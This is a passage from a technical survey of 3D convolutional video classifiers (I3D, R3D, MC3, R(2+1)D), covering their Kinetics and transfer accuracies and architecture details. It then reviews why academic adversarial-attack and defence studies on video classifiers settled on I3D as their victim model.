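The four networks differ in the number of frames they use as well as in design. *Non-local Neural Networks* reports a more direct test of the 3D filters, comparing 2D and inflated versions of the same ResNet. On the validation set, inflation raised accuracy from 71.8% to 73.3% for ResNet-50 and from 73.1% to 74.4% for ResNet-101. These gains are much smaller than I3D's 8.6-point lead over the two-stream network, which suggests much of that lead comes from other differences, such as the longer clips.

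The comparison also showed that the value of optical flow depends on the dataset. When Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D directly on HMDB-51, the flow stream scored 61.9% and the RGB stream 49.8%. On miniKinetics, the RGB stream scored higher, at 74.1% to 69.6%. They thought the shaky cameras in many Kinetics videos made the flow harder to use.

### Transfer to UCF-101 and HMDB-51

Carreira and Zisserman next tested whether training on Kinetics helps a network with other datasets. They either froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new final classifier on UCF-101 or HMDB-51, or fine-tuned the network, continuing to train all its weights on the new dataset. The table gives the results for networks pretrained on miniKinetics, using the first of the three standard splits into training and test videos for UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

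| Network | UCF-101: no video pretraining | UCF-101: frozen | UCF-101: fine-tuned | HMDB-51: no video pretraining | HMDB-51: frozen | HMDB-51: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 81.0 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 36.0 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| C3D copy | 49.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 24.3 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| Two-stream | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 58.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 |
| 3D-Fused | 89.3 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
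| Two-stream I3D | 93.4 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 75.9 |

Pretraining improved every network's results on both datasets, but by very different amounts. I3D's error on UCF-101 fell by almost half, while the two-stream network's barely changed. Even with its pretrained weights frozen, I3D did better than when Carreira and Zisserman trained all its weights directly on the small datasets.

Two-stream I3D, initialized with ImageNet weights and pretrained on the full Kinetics-400, averaged 98.0% on UCF-101 and 80.7% on HMDB-51 over the three splits. The best earlier results were 94.6% and 70.3%. Without ImageNet, I3D's accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.8% and 80.9%.

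### What the transfer experiments isolate

The table lists each network with and without pretraining on video, which isolates the effect of that pretraining. The experiments also isolate the effect of the ImageNet weights on transfer. Those weights added 2.6 points on Kinetics but made no clear difference on UCF-101 or HMDB-51 once I3D had trained on the full Kinetics dataset.

The amount of training video also matters. The RGB stream reached 66.4% on HMDB-51 after training on miniKinetics and 74.8% after training on the full dataset. Carreira and Zisserman suggested that 3D networks may need large amounts of data to learn motion features that generalize to new videos. The full dataset also has more labels, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of more video. Smaira and colleagues later kept the 700 labels fixed and varied only the number of training clips, though they measured accuracy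 on Kinetics rather than transfer to other datasets. I3D's validation accuracy rose from 38.8% with 100 clips per label to 48.6% with 200 and 58.1% with 600.

Carreira and Zisserman attribute I3D's larger gain mainly to its processing every frame at 25 frames per second, while the other networks take fewer frames. They argue that scattered video frames are not very different from a set of ImageNet photographs, so a network that receives only such frames has less to learn from Kinetics. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which would have required training the same I3D on sparser frames or shorter clips.

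Their own table doesn't settle the matter either. The C3D copy, which takes consecutive frames, gained the most from pretraining, and that fits the explanation. But it was also the only network that started from random weights, so it had the most to gain. Chen and colleagues trained about 300 networks under matched conditions and found that 2D and 3D networks transfer about equally well once other differences between them are removed. This is evidence against the 3D filters as the cause, although most of the networks they trained took frames spread evenly over the video, unlike I3D.

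Carreira and Zisserman also left open whether I3D beat the original C3D because Kinetics is a better dataset than Sports-1M or because I3D is a better network. Their results suggest that the network is the reason. Pretrained on miniKinetics, their C3D copy reached 79.9% on UCF-101, close to the 82.3% of the original C3D, which had trained on over a million sports videos. I3D's RGB stream reached 91.8% after the same miniKinetics pretraining. The 79.9% is for one split and the 91.8% is an average over three, but that does not explain such a large gap. The comparison does not show which feature of I3D is responsible, since the two networks differ in depth, clip length, image size and starting weights.

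### Kinetics-400 accuracy since I3D

In 2020, Chen and colleagues found that I3D was still competitive with newer convolutional networks when it used a ResNet-50 base and no temporal downsampling. A stronger base network alone improved its accuracy on Kinetics-400 by 4%. They concluded that recent designs had mostly made networks more efficient, not more accurate.

Pretraining on much larger collections raised accuracy further. *Large scale weakly supervised pre training for video action recognition* reports 81.3% on Kinetics for the related network R(2+1)D, which is 3.6 points above the previous best. The gain came entirely from pretraining, and at that scale pretraining on videos worked better than pretraining on images and then inflating the network.

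I3D's RGB stream scored 72.1% on the validation set, and its two streams together scored 75.7%. Some more recent networks are much more accurate. *DVFL-Net* (2025) reaches 83.1% with 22 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 25 million in I3D's two streams. *Enhancing Spatio-Temporal Zero-shot Action Recognition with Language-driven Description Attributes* (2025) reaches 87.5% on 224×224 frames and 88.8% on 336×336 frames. It builds on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, and was the most accurate of the CLIP-based methods it was compared with. *CoDAT* (2026), a small model for devices with limited computing power, reaches 73.3%, or 73.6% when it averages over several clips and crops, which is above I3D's RGB stream but below its two streams together.

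Kinetics-400 remains a standard benchmark, and the 2025 survey *Image-to-Video Transfer Learning based on Image-Language Foundation Models* lists it among the most widely used for action recognition. It is now also used to evaluate networks pretrained without its labels. In *LeVJEPA* and *OneVision-Encoder* (2026), researchers freeze such a network and train only a small classifier on top, much as Carreira and Zisserman did with UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Inflation is still in use, and *VideoSEMA* describes pretraining on ImageNet and then inflating the network as a common way to train a video model.

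## Three related networks: R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D

Carreira and Zisserman could not isolate the effect of the 3D filters because the networks they compared differed in too many other ways. A Facebook group led by Du Tran, who had also led the work on C3D, ran a narrower comparison in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They varied the type of convolution in one 18-layer network and trained every version from random weights on Kinetics. Later papers often date the work to 2018, when it appeared at a conference. Three of its networks, R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, became common victim models alongside I3D.

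### The shared 18-layer network

All the versions are residual networks (ResNets), which consist of blocks that each add their input to the output of their convolutions. The convolutions then only have to learn a change to the input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The Facebook network has one convolutional layer at the start, then eight blocks of two convolutional layers each, and a final layer that turns 512 averaged values into 400 scores.

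The input is a clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels. In R3D, every convolution is 3D. The first layer's filters cover 3 frames and 7×7 pixels, and all later filters are 3×3×3. The layers form five groups, and the table gives the size of each group's output.

| Group | Channels | Height × width | Time steps in R3D and R(2+1)D | Time steps in MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 64 | 56×56 | 16 | 16 |
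| 2 | 64 | 56×56 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 128 | 28×28 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 14×14 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 512 | 7×7 | 2 | 16 |

The MC in MC3 stands for "mixed convolution", and the 3 is the first group with 2D filters. Groups 1 and 2 use 3D filters, while groups 3 to 5 process each time step separately. The idea was that early layers detect motion and later layers only need to process the resulting features. Tran and colleagues also built MC2, MC4 and MC5, which switch to 2D at other points, and reversed versions such as rMC3, which uses 2D filters in groups 1 and 2 and 3D filters from group 3 on.

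MC3 has 11.7 million weights, about a third of R3D's 33.4 million, because it uses flat filters in the upper groups, which have the most channels, and a flat filter has a third of the weights of a 3×3×3 one. But PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.video.resnet*, the public release of the three networks, lists slightly more operations for MC3, 43.3 billion against R3D's 40.7 billion. The flat layers don't shorten the clip, so the upper groups process all 16 time steps.

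MC3 also has a shorter temporal range. Only five of its layers have 3-frame filters, so no value in its upper groups depends on more than 11 frames, and only the final average combines the whole clip.

### Splitting the 3D filter

R(2+1)D replaces each 3D convolution with two layers. The first applies 1×3×3 filters, which cover one time step, and the second applies 3×1×1 filters, which cover a single position over three time steps. Batch normalisation and a ReLU come between the two layers.

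Spatial and temporal filters can detect a direction of movement together, but neither kind can alone. In the earlier example, a dot moves from left to right, with [9, 0] as frame 1 and [0, 9] as frame 2. Spatial filter A has weights [1, 0] and responds to a dot on the left, and spatial filter B has weights [0, 1] and responds to a dot on the right. A temporal filter then adds A's response in the earlier frame to B's response in the later one. The sum is 18 when the clip plays forwards and 0 when it plays backwards, the same as for the single filter that spanned both frames.

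This took two spatial filters to reproduce one 3D filter, so the number of spatial filters matters. Tran and colleagues chose it to keep the number of weights the same. For a layer with N_in input channels, N_out output channels and t×d×d filters, the number of intermediate filters is

M = ⌊ t·d²·N_in·N_out / (d²·N_in + t·N_out) ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The numerator is the number of weights in the full 3D layer. The denominator is what each intermediate filter costs: d²·N_in weights of its own, plus t·N_out weights in the temporal filters that read its output.

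A 3D layer with a 3×3×3 kernel and 64 channels in and out has 3 × 9 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights. Each intermediate filter in the factorized layer adds 9 × 64 + 3 × 64 = 768 weights, so M = 110,592 / 768 = 144 filters are needed to match the 3D layer. The 144 spatial filters widen the layer from 64 channels to 144 and hold 82,944 weights. The 64 temporal filters narrow it back to 64 channels and hold 27,648 weights, which brings the total to 110,592.

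### Where the released code departs from the formula

The first layer doesn't follow the formula. It has 3 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3×7×7 kernel, so M should be 28,224 / 339, or 83 after rounding down. The paper's appendix and the released code both set M to 45 instead. This gives the split layer 15,255 weights, just over half the 28,224 in R3D's first layer, although the appendix states that the two layers have the same number.

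The code departs from the formula in a second place, with a larger effect. It computes M once for each block and uses it for both convolutions. That is correct when the number of channels stays the same, but three blocks double it. In the first block of group 3, the first convolution goes from 64 channels to 128, and M is 230. The second goes from 128 to 128 and should have 288 intermediate filters, but the code reuses 230.

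As a result, the released R(2+1)D has 31,505,325 weights, although the paper lists 33.3 million. It has 1.87 million fewer weights than the released R3D, and almost all of that difference comes from those three blocks. A model built from the published formula will have layers of the wrong size for the released weights.

### Results on Kinetics

Tran's group resized the frames to 128×171 pixels and cropped a random 112×112 square. Training ran for 45 million clips, or about 190 per training video, which is close to the number of passes I3D's RGB stream made. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the Kinetics-400 validation set for 16-frame clips.

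| Network | Weights (millions) | One clip | Average of 10 clips | Released weights, 5 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, all frames stacked as channels | 11.4 | 47.0% | 58.9% | |
| 2D, frame by frame | 11.4 | 50.3% | 60.5% | |
| R3D | 33.4 | 52.5% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| MC3 | 11.7 | 53.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| rMC3 | 33.0 | 53.2% | 65.0% | |
| R(2+1)D | 33.3 | 56.8% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

Filters that span time improved accuracy. MC3 beat the frame-by-frame network by 4.2 points with only 0.3 million more weights, so network size can't explain the gain. The advantage also grew with clip length. When clips went from 8 frames to 16, R3D rose from 61.8% to 64.2% and R(2+1)D from 64.8% to 68.0%, while the network that stacks its frames as channels fell from 59.5% to 58.9%.

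The results are much weaker evidence about where in the network the 3D filters belong. The half-point gap between R3D and MC3 is about 100 of the 20,000 validation videos, and rMC3, which was designed to test the opposite idea, did as well as MC3. Xie and colleagues, whose I3D experiments favoured 3D filters near the top, noted that the differences in the Facebook study were small and mixed up with differences in computation.

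Besides using different filters, MC3 keeps 16 time steps to the end, while R3D finishes with two. Chen and colleagues found that pooling over time tends to weaken what a network learns about motion. Some of MC3's success may therefore come from keeping its time steps, in which case that success would be poor evidence that the upper layers don't need 3D filters.

Every network's accuracy is more than 10 points lower in the one-clip column than in the ten-clip column. If a study gives its victim model a single clip per video, the model's accuracy is likely to be closer to the one-clip figure.

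Clip length also affects accuracy at test time. An R(2+1)D trained on 8-frame clips scored 64.8% when tested on 8 frames but only 59.0% when tested on 32, although the network accepts both lengths. Training on 32-frame clips gave 69.4%, and accuracy over a whole video was highest at that length. This training took 59.8 hours on 64 GPUs, compared with 11.8 hours for 8-frame clips. With fine-tuning on longer clips, the 8-frame network reached 68.0% in a total of 20.5 hours.

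### Why the split filters did better

R(2+1)D had a lower error than R3D on both the training and validation videos. Reduced overfitting alone would not explain this, because it should leave the training error the same or raise it. The gap in training error was larger between the 34-layer versions of the two networks than between shallower ones. Tran and colleagues concluded that separating the spatial and temporal convolutions makes the network easier to optimise, especially when it is deep.

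They also pointed to the extra ReLU between the two layers, which doubles the number of nonlinear steps and lets the network represent more complicated functions. That could also lower the training error, but they didn't train an R(2+1)D without the extra ReLUs, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

Some later evidence casts doubt on the importance of the ReLU. In *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2019) split 3D convolutions into one layer that mixes the channels and another that filters each channel separately over space and time. Removing the ReLUs between those layers made no notable difference to accuracy. This does not settle the question for R(2+1)D, which splits its convolutions differently.

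Splitting convolutions doesn't always improve accuracy by making training easier. The 101-layer channel-separated network had a higher training error but a lower test error than its plain 3D counterpart, whereas R(2+1)D lowered both. Adding a space-time split to a 50-layer channel-separated network reduced its accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%.

Xie and colleagues split the filters of I3D itself, which raised accuracy on Kinetics from 71.1% to 72.2% and cut the number of weights from 12.06 million to 8.77 million. They credited the gain in accuracy to less overfitting. R(2+1)D, by contrast, was designed to keep the number of weights unchanged, so each explanation could be right for its own network.

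### How the family differs from I3D

| | I3D, RGB stream | R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 64 frames at 224×224 | 16 frames at 112×112 |
| Values in one clip | 9.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Image network behind the design | Inception-v1 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting weights | ImageNet, inflated (random in some checkpoints) | Random |
| First layer | Covers 7 frames, halves the time steps | Covers 3 frames, keeps the time steps |
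| Weights | 12.7 million | 33.4, 11.7 and 33.3 million |
| Operations per clip | 107.9 billion | 40.7, 43.3 and 40.5 billion |
| Validation accuracy | 72.1% (67.5% from random weights) | 64.2%, 64.7% and 68.0% |

I3D loses most of its lead in accuracy without ImageNet pretraining. When trained from scratch, its RGB stream is about as accurate as the 18-layer R(2+1)D, which takes clips with a sixteenth as many input values. The comparison is rough because I3D's predictions are averaged over the whole video and R(2+1)D's over ten clips.

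The Facebook networks were not inflated from an image network, so they have no image network's responses to match, and the boring-video fixed point doesn't apply to them. Inflating an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 into R3D's layout would produce a small ResNet I3D. R(2+1)D is harder to initialize this way because ResNet-18 has no layer of 144 filters to copy. Not every network called I3D starts from ImageNet weights. For example, PyTorchVideo's *Model Zoo and Benchmarks* lists a ResNet-50 I3D with no pretraining and an accuracy of 73.3%.

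Tran and colleagues also trained a 34-layer R(2+1)D, which is stronger than the 18-layer version and easily confused with it. On colour frames it reached 72.0% from random weights and 74.3% after pretraining on Sports-1M. With an optical flow stream added, it reached 75.4%, slightly below two-stream I3D's 75.7%. Fine-tuned from Kinetics, its colour stream scored 96.8% on UCF-101 and 74.5% on HMDB-51, compared with 95.6% and 74.8% for I3D's colour stream.

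When both networks used two streams, I3D kept a clearer lead on the small datasets, with 98.0% to 97.3% on UCF-101 and 80.7% to 78.7% on HMDB-51. The Facebook group attributed this to its use of Farnebäck's optical flow method, which is about ten times faster than I3D's TV-L1 but less accurate. *Large scale weakly supervised pre training for video action recognition* reports that pretraining on 65 million Instagram videos raised the 34-layer network's accuracy on Kinetics to 79.1%.

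### Other tasks

The networks' ranking by accuracy on Kinetics doesn't necessarily hold on other tasks. de Lima, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Deepfake Detection using Spatiotemporal Convolutional Networks*, trained all four to tell real videos of faces from synthetic ones. R3D was the most accurate at 98.3%, followed by R(2+1)D at 98.1%, MC3 at 97.5% and I3D at 92.3%. I3D started from weights trained on a different video dataset, Charades, while the others started from Kinetics weights, which may partly explain its last place. The paper's weight counts are slightly lower than usual (31.30 million for R(2+1)D, for example) because the final layer has two labels instead of 400.

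Researchers still build on the 18-layer networks. *Effects of Different Attention Mechanisms Applied on 3D Models in Video Classification* (2026) adds layers to versions of all three, and raises the accuracy of its MC3 version on 101 actions from 81.2% to 86.1%. *Ampe-DB* (2026), which introduces a dataset of a Ghanaian game, uses the released R(2+1)D with frozen weights to turn each clip into 512 numbers for a small classifier. The dataset's movement labels distinguish left from right, so the training clips could not be mirrored as usual.

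## Choosing a model to attack: why studies settled on I3D

Researchers rarely say much about why they chose a particular victim model. Most call their victims "state-of-the-art" or "representative" without further explanation. I3D was first attacked in 2019 and has been a common choice ever since, though no more common than the older C3D.

### Early victims: LSTM networks and C3D

Xingxing Wei and colleagues published the first white-box attack on a video classifier in 2018. They attacked models that combined an image network with a recurrent layer, like the LSTM models that came before I3D. According to Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Wei's group chose these models to study how a perturbation in a few frames spreads to the others, because a recurrent layer carries information from frame to frame. Later that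 year, Shasha Li and colleagues trained a generator network to produce perturbations for C3D, and Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues attacked a two-stream network.

I3D became a target in 2019, when Jiang and colleagues attacked it and an LSTM network in what they describe as the first black-box attack on video classifiers. Their I3D was much more accurate on clean videos, scoring 64.7% on Kinetics-400 against 53.2% for the LSTM network, and 63.7% against 44.4% on HMDB-51. Targeted attacks succeeded less often on the LSTM network, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to its lower accuracy.

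In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) still attacked two older networks, C3D and LRCN, an LSTM-based network by Donahue and colleagues. They called the two "the main methods of video classification". Their source for C3D is a 2018 paper by Hara, Kataoka and Satoh on 3D versions of ResNet, so their C3D may not be the eight-layer network that Tran and colleagues built.

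In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) attacked a wider range of models: two versions of I3D (one based on Inception and one on ResNet-101), C3D, an LSTM network, a 3D ResNet and P3D, which splits its 3D filters much as R(2+1)D does.

### SlowFast, TPN and non-local networks

Pony and colleagues attacked I3D's RGB stream first and then R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, complained that researchers had tried the existing white-box attacks only on "traditional" models. They chose three networks that treat time differently:

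- an I3D based on ResNet-50;
- SlowFast, which has one pathway for every fourth frame and another for all of them;
- ir-CSN, one of the channel-separated networks from Tran's group.

Oddly, the attacks they criticized included the one by Pony and colleagues, whose main target was also an I3D. The critics' own paper thus classed one I3D as traditional and another as state-of-the-art, although the two had different base networks.

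*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) kept C3D and I3D as targets and added SlowFast and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), which combines features from several layers to recognise actions performed at different speeds.

*Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) crafted perturbations on image networks and tested them on SlowFast, TPN and non-local networks, each in a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 version, but not on plain I3D. A non-local network is an I3D with an added operation that lets the response at one position draw on every other position in the clip. The six models scored between 75.2% and 79.7% on clean Kinetics-400 videos, all above the 72.1% of the original I3D's RGB stream.

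Wei and colleagues do not explain why they left out plain I3D. Input format may have been a factor, since transfer tests are simplest when all the networks accept the same clips. Pony and colleagues could not test transfer between I3D and the three Facebook networks because their I3D took 90 frames at 224×224 pixels and the others took 16 frames at 112×112.

Recent studies differ on whether to use I3D. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested its defence on C3D and I3D. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same two models, plus two language models that accept video. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) used C3D, SlowFast, TSN and TSM, but not I3D. TSN averages an image network's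 predictions over frames from across the video, and TSM lets an image network exchange some of its channels between neighbouring frames.

### Fourteen studies and their victims

The table lists these studies by the year in which each first became public.

| Year | Study | What it tested | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Xingxing Wei and colleagues | White-box attack on a few frames | LSTM-type networks |
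| 2018 | Shasha Li and colleagues | Universal perturbations from a generator | C3D |
| 2018 | Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues | Attack on colour and flow | Two-stream network |
| 2019 | Jiang and colleagues | Query attack | I3D, LSTM network |
| 2019 | Wei and colleagues | Query attack on selected frames | C3D, LSTM network |
| 2019 | Chen and colleagues | Perturbed extra frames at the end | I3D (two versions), C3D, LSTM network, 3D ResNet, P3D |
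| 2020 | Pony and colleagues | Flickering colour | I3D, R3D, MC3, R(2+1)D |
| 2020 | Hwang and colleagues | Attack on one frame | I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN |
| 2021 | Li and colleagues | Query attack | I3D, C3D, SlowFast, TPN |
| 2021 | Wei and colleagues | Transfer from image networks | Non-local, SlowFast, TPN |
| 2024 | Song and colleagues | Defence | I3D, C3D |
| 2025 | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | Query attack | C3D, SlowFast, TSM, TSN |
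| 2025 | Tang and colleagues | Attack without queries | I3D, C3D, two video language models |
| 2026 | Plinskiy and colleagues | Benchmark | 19 networks, including R(2+1)D, TPN, TSM and TSN |

The benchmark's software supports I3D, C3D and SlowFast, but its published results include none of them, so the benchmark isn't counted for those networks. Each study counts once per network, regardless of version.

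| Network | 2018–2019 (6 studies) | 2020–2021 (4 studies) | 2024–2026 (4 studies) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C3D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| LSTM networks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SlowFast | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| TPN | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R3D, MC3 or R(2+1)D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

I3D and C3D are tied, but the tie depends on how the models are classified. Counting non-local networks as I3D would raise I3D's count to eight, and C3D's count would drop to six if the 2019 query study actually used a 3D ResNet. The R3D family would gain one if it included the 3D ResNet that Chen and colleagues attacked.

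The fourteen studies are a small sample, include none from 2022 or 2023, and aren't independent. Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University co-wrote three of them, and Shasha Li co-wrote two. The three Fudan papers each use a different set of victim models, so even one group of collaborators did not settle on I3D.

### The reasons that authors state

Pony and colleagues give the most specific reason for choosing I3D. They write that "common video classification networks are based upon its architecture", and they expected their findings to apply to those networks too. Their claim about the architecture is well supported. Non-local networks are extended I3Ds, and Hwang and colleagues describe SlowFast's fast pathway as having I3D's structure with a different temporal stride. I3D was not the only early target that later networks built on, though, since Hwang and colleagues also describe SlowFast as an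 extension of the two-stream approach.

It is less clear whether findings on I3D carry over to other networks. Hwang and colleagues found that attacking a single frame of I3D works best on every fourth frame, and they traced this pattern to the strides of its first layers and the uneven weights of its first filters. SlowFast is weakest at the frames that both of its pathways receive, while in ir-CSN all frames are similarly vulnerable. A study of I3D alone would therefore have found a pattern that related networks don't share. However, Pony and colleagues found that their flickering attack also worked on R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, which don't descend from I3D, although they had to compute a new perturbation for each network.

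The argument is also weaker now because several networks in the 2026 benchmark, such as TimeSformer and Video Swin, are transformers, which relate different parts of a clip through attention rather than 3D filters.

Tang and colleagues say they chose C3D and I3D because the models balance accuracy and efficiency well, are open source, and are "de-facto baselines" for testing robustness. They name SlowFast and X3D as representative video networks in the same paragraph, but attack the two older models.

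Jiang, Chen, Hwang and Li and their colleagues also all describe their victim models as "state-of-the-art". That was a fair reason to prefer I3D to an LSTM network in 2019, but it was less convincing by 2021. In the study by Li and colleagues, I3D had the lowest clean accuracy of the four victims on UCF-101, at 71.7%, against 74.3% for TPN, 78.8% for C3D and 85.4% for SlowFast. It had the highest on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, but by less than two points.

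### Published weights and model libraries

Researchers can attack a network much sooner if someone else has already trained it. DeepMind released I3D's code and weights for TensorFlow in 2017, the year the paper came out. Torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, added R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D in 2019. MMAction2, an open-source toolbox for training and testing video networks, came out in 2020, and PyTorchVideo came out in 2021.

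The attack studies largely relied on these releases. Pony and colleagues used DeepMind's code for I3D and torchvision for the other three networks, so they had to work in two frameworks. Hwang and colleagues took all three of their target models, already trained, from MMAction2. Li and colleagues trained theirs with MMAction2's default settings.

This is good evidence that availability matters, and Tang and colleagues say so explicitly. Availability explains I3D's early lead over the R3D family, whose weights reached PyTorch's own library two years later. It explains much less after 2020, when MMAction2 offered I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN together. It also doesn't explain a preference for I3D over C3D, which also had public weights. Some groups didn't need published weights. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained all six target models in their transfer study from scratch on Kinetics.

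Public weights also make I3D a useful substitute model. In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues list C3D, I3D, LRCN and a two-stream network as public models on which an attacker could craft perturbations. Tang and colleagues let the attacker extract features from a pretrained C3D or I3D. If the victim is also an I3D, a study should state whether it has the same weights as the attacker's copy. If it does, the attacker has full access to the victim, and calling the attack black-box is misleading.

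### Kinetics labels and colour input

If all the victim models share one list of labels, researchers can use the same videos and target labels on each of them. Plinskiy and colleagues give this as a reason for running their benchmark on Kinetics-400, which most of their networks support. But this is a reason to choose the dataset rather than I3D in particular, since any network trained on Kinetics benefits equally. The original C3D was at a disadvantage because Tran and colleagues had trained it on sports videos, but SlowFast, TPN and the R3D family had no such disadvantage.

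Three of the seven I3D studies didn't use Kinetics videos. Two of them, by Chen and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, used UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and the third, by Li and colleagues, used UCF-101 and Jester. Each group therefore needed versions of I3D trained on the labels of its own datasets.

I3D's RGB stream is also easy to attack on its own. A gradient attack on a flow-based network must calculate how each pixel affects the optical flow, which ordinary flow algorithms don't provide. Inkawhich and colleagues solved this by estimating the flow with FlowNet2, a neural network that gradients can pass through. Jiang, Chen, Pony and their respective colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only the RGB stream. Of these, Pony and colleagues comment on the choice, describing the flow stream as "easier to influence".

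The older two-stream network had a weak colour (RGB) stream. Without flow it lost 15 points of accuracy on UCF-101, while I3D pretrained on Kinetics lost only two or three, so I3D's RGB stream is a respectable classifier by itself. None of the authors make this argument, but it fits their choice of I3D. It gives no reason to prefer I3D over C3D, SlowFast or the R3D family, which also run on colour frames alone.

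### Computing cost

Attacks on video take a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues attacked each of 32 frame positions separately, on 4,000 videos, with 30 gradient steps each time, which took 3.8 million gradient computations per network for a single perturbation budget. The targeted query attack by Li and colleagues on I3D used 76,708 queries per video on average, or about 7.7 million for one video from each of the 101 classes in UCF-101.

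The computation I3D needs depends on the size of the clip. On its usual 64-frame clip, the RGB stream needs more than twice as many operations as R3D or R(2+1)D on their much smaller clips. The number of operations in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of input values, so on the 90-frame clips that Pony and colleagues used, I3D would need nearly four times as many as those two models. I3D required by far the most computation of the four models they attacked, so they can't have chosen it to save computation.

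Tang and colleagues mostly cut their clips to 16 frames at 112×112. At that size, I3D needs only about 7 billion operations on the same estimate, a sixth of what R3D needs, which gives some support to their remark about efficiency. But the accuracies that made I3D famous come from much larger inputs. By 2025, its balance of accuracy and efficiency was no longer exceptional, since networks such as DVFL-Net were more accurate with fewer weights.

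### Comparing with earlier results

Researchers have to show that a new attack beats older ones, which gives them a reason to test it on the same models. Reusing a model also makes sense when testing a defence, because a defence is only worth testing where the attack works without it. Song and colleagues tested their defence against the attack of Li and colleagues, which had already fooled I3D on 97.4% of UCF-101 videos when any wrong label counted as a success.

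Attacking the same model doesn't make published numbers comparable, however. For untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 videos, Jiang and colleagues needed 3,642 queries on average, and Li and colleagues, two years later, needed 4,887. The newer attack looks worse by these figures, but Li and colleagues found that it beat a third attack, which they say had already beaten the one by Jiang and colleagues.

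The two studies differ in at least four ways:

- Jiang and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by 5% of its range, and Li and colleagues by just under 4%.
- The clips had 32 frames in the 2019 study and 16 in the 2021 one.
- The I3Ds were different too, with clean accuracies of 91.3% and 71.7%.
- Li and colleagues included failed attacks in their average, and Jiang and colleagues left them out.

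A fair comparison therefore means rerunning the older attack on the new target, as several groups have done. Li and colleagues reran two earlier attacks and dropped another because they couldn't replicate its results. Hwang and colleagues took an attack that Xingxing Wei and colleagues had designed for LSTM networks and ran it on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN. Researchers who are rerunning attacks anyway could just as well use a newer network.

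Habit is probably one reason researchers choose I3D, then, but it also leads them to choose other networks. Ramesh Babu and colleagues list results for at least seven earlier attacks on each of TSM, TSN and C3D, including those of Jiang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, both of which originally targeted I3D. Anyone who wants to compare results with that table has a reason to attack the networks it covers and leave out I3D.

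### I3D outside attack research

People also still use I3D for purposes other than attacks. The best known is the Fréchet Video Distance, a score for generated video that Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues proposed in 2018. It passes a set of real videos and a set of generated ones through an I3D trained on Kinetics, then compares the mean and covariance of the network's internal features for the two sets. A smaller distance means that the generated videos look more like the real ones, as measured by I3D's features.

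Scores for video generators are comparable across papers only if everyone uses the same I3D weights, so developers have a reason to keep the old checkpoint working in current software. This also makes the checkpoint easier for attack researchers to use, though it is unclear whether that has influenced anyone's choice of target model.

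## Preparing the model: versions, clip lengths and clean accuracy

The I3Ds attacked by Jiang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues differ by almost 20 percentage points in clean accuracy on UCF-101. This is partly because researchers use the name I3D for several networks, and partly because each group trained its own copy and chose which frames to feed it. These choices affect what an attack success rate means, so researchers have to settle them before running any attacks.

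### Networks that share the name

The original I3D is an inflated Inception-v1. A few months after it came out, *Non-local Neural Networks* described an inflated ResNet and called that I3D too. Much of the software that attack researchers use contains only the ResNet version. MMAction2's *Model Zoo Summary* lists six checkpoints under the title of Carreira and Zisserman's paper, all with a ResNet-50 base and three with non-local operations. Across the six, accuracy on Kinetics-400 ranges from 73.47% to 76.21%, and the number of operations per clip varies by a factor of nearly four. The programmer PPPrior notes in *I3D-PyTorch* that its code uses a ResNet, unlike the models in the original paper, but few users of such code mention this when they report results.

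The table compares four versions. The last column gives the factor by which the first convolution and first pooling layer together shorten the clip.

| Version | First-layer filter (frames × pixels) | Time stride, first convolution | Time stride, first pooling | Training clip | Clip shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception I3D (Carreira and Zisserman) | 7×7×7 | 2 | 1 | 64 consecutive frames, 224×224 | 2 |
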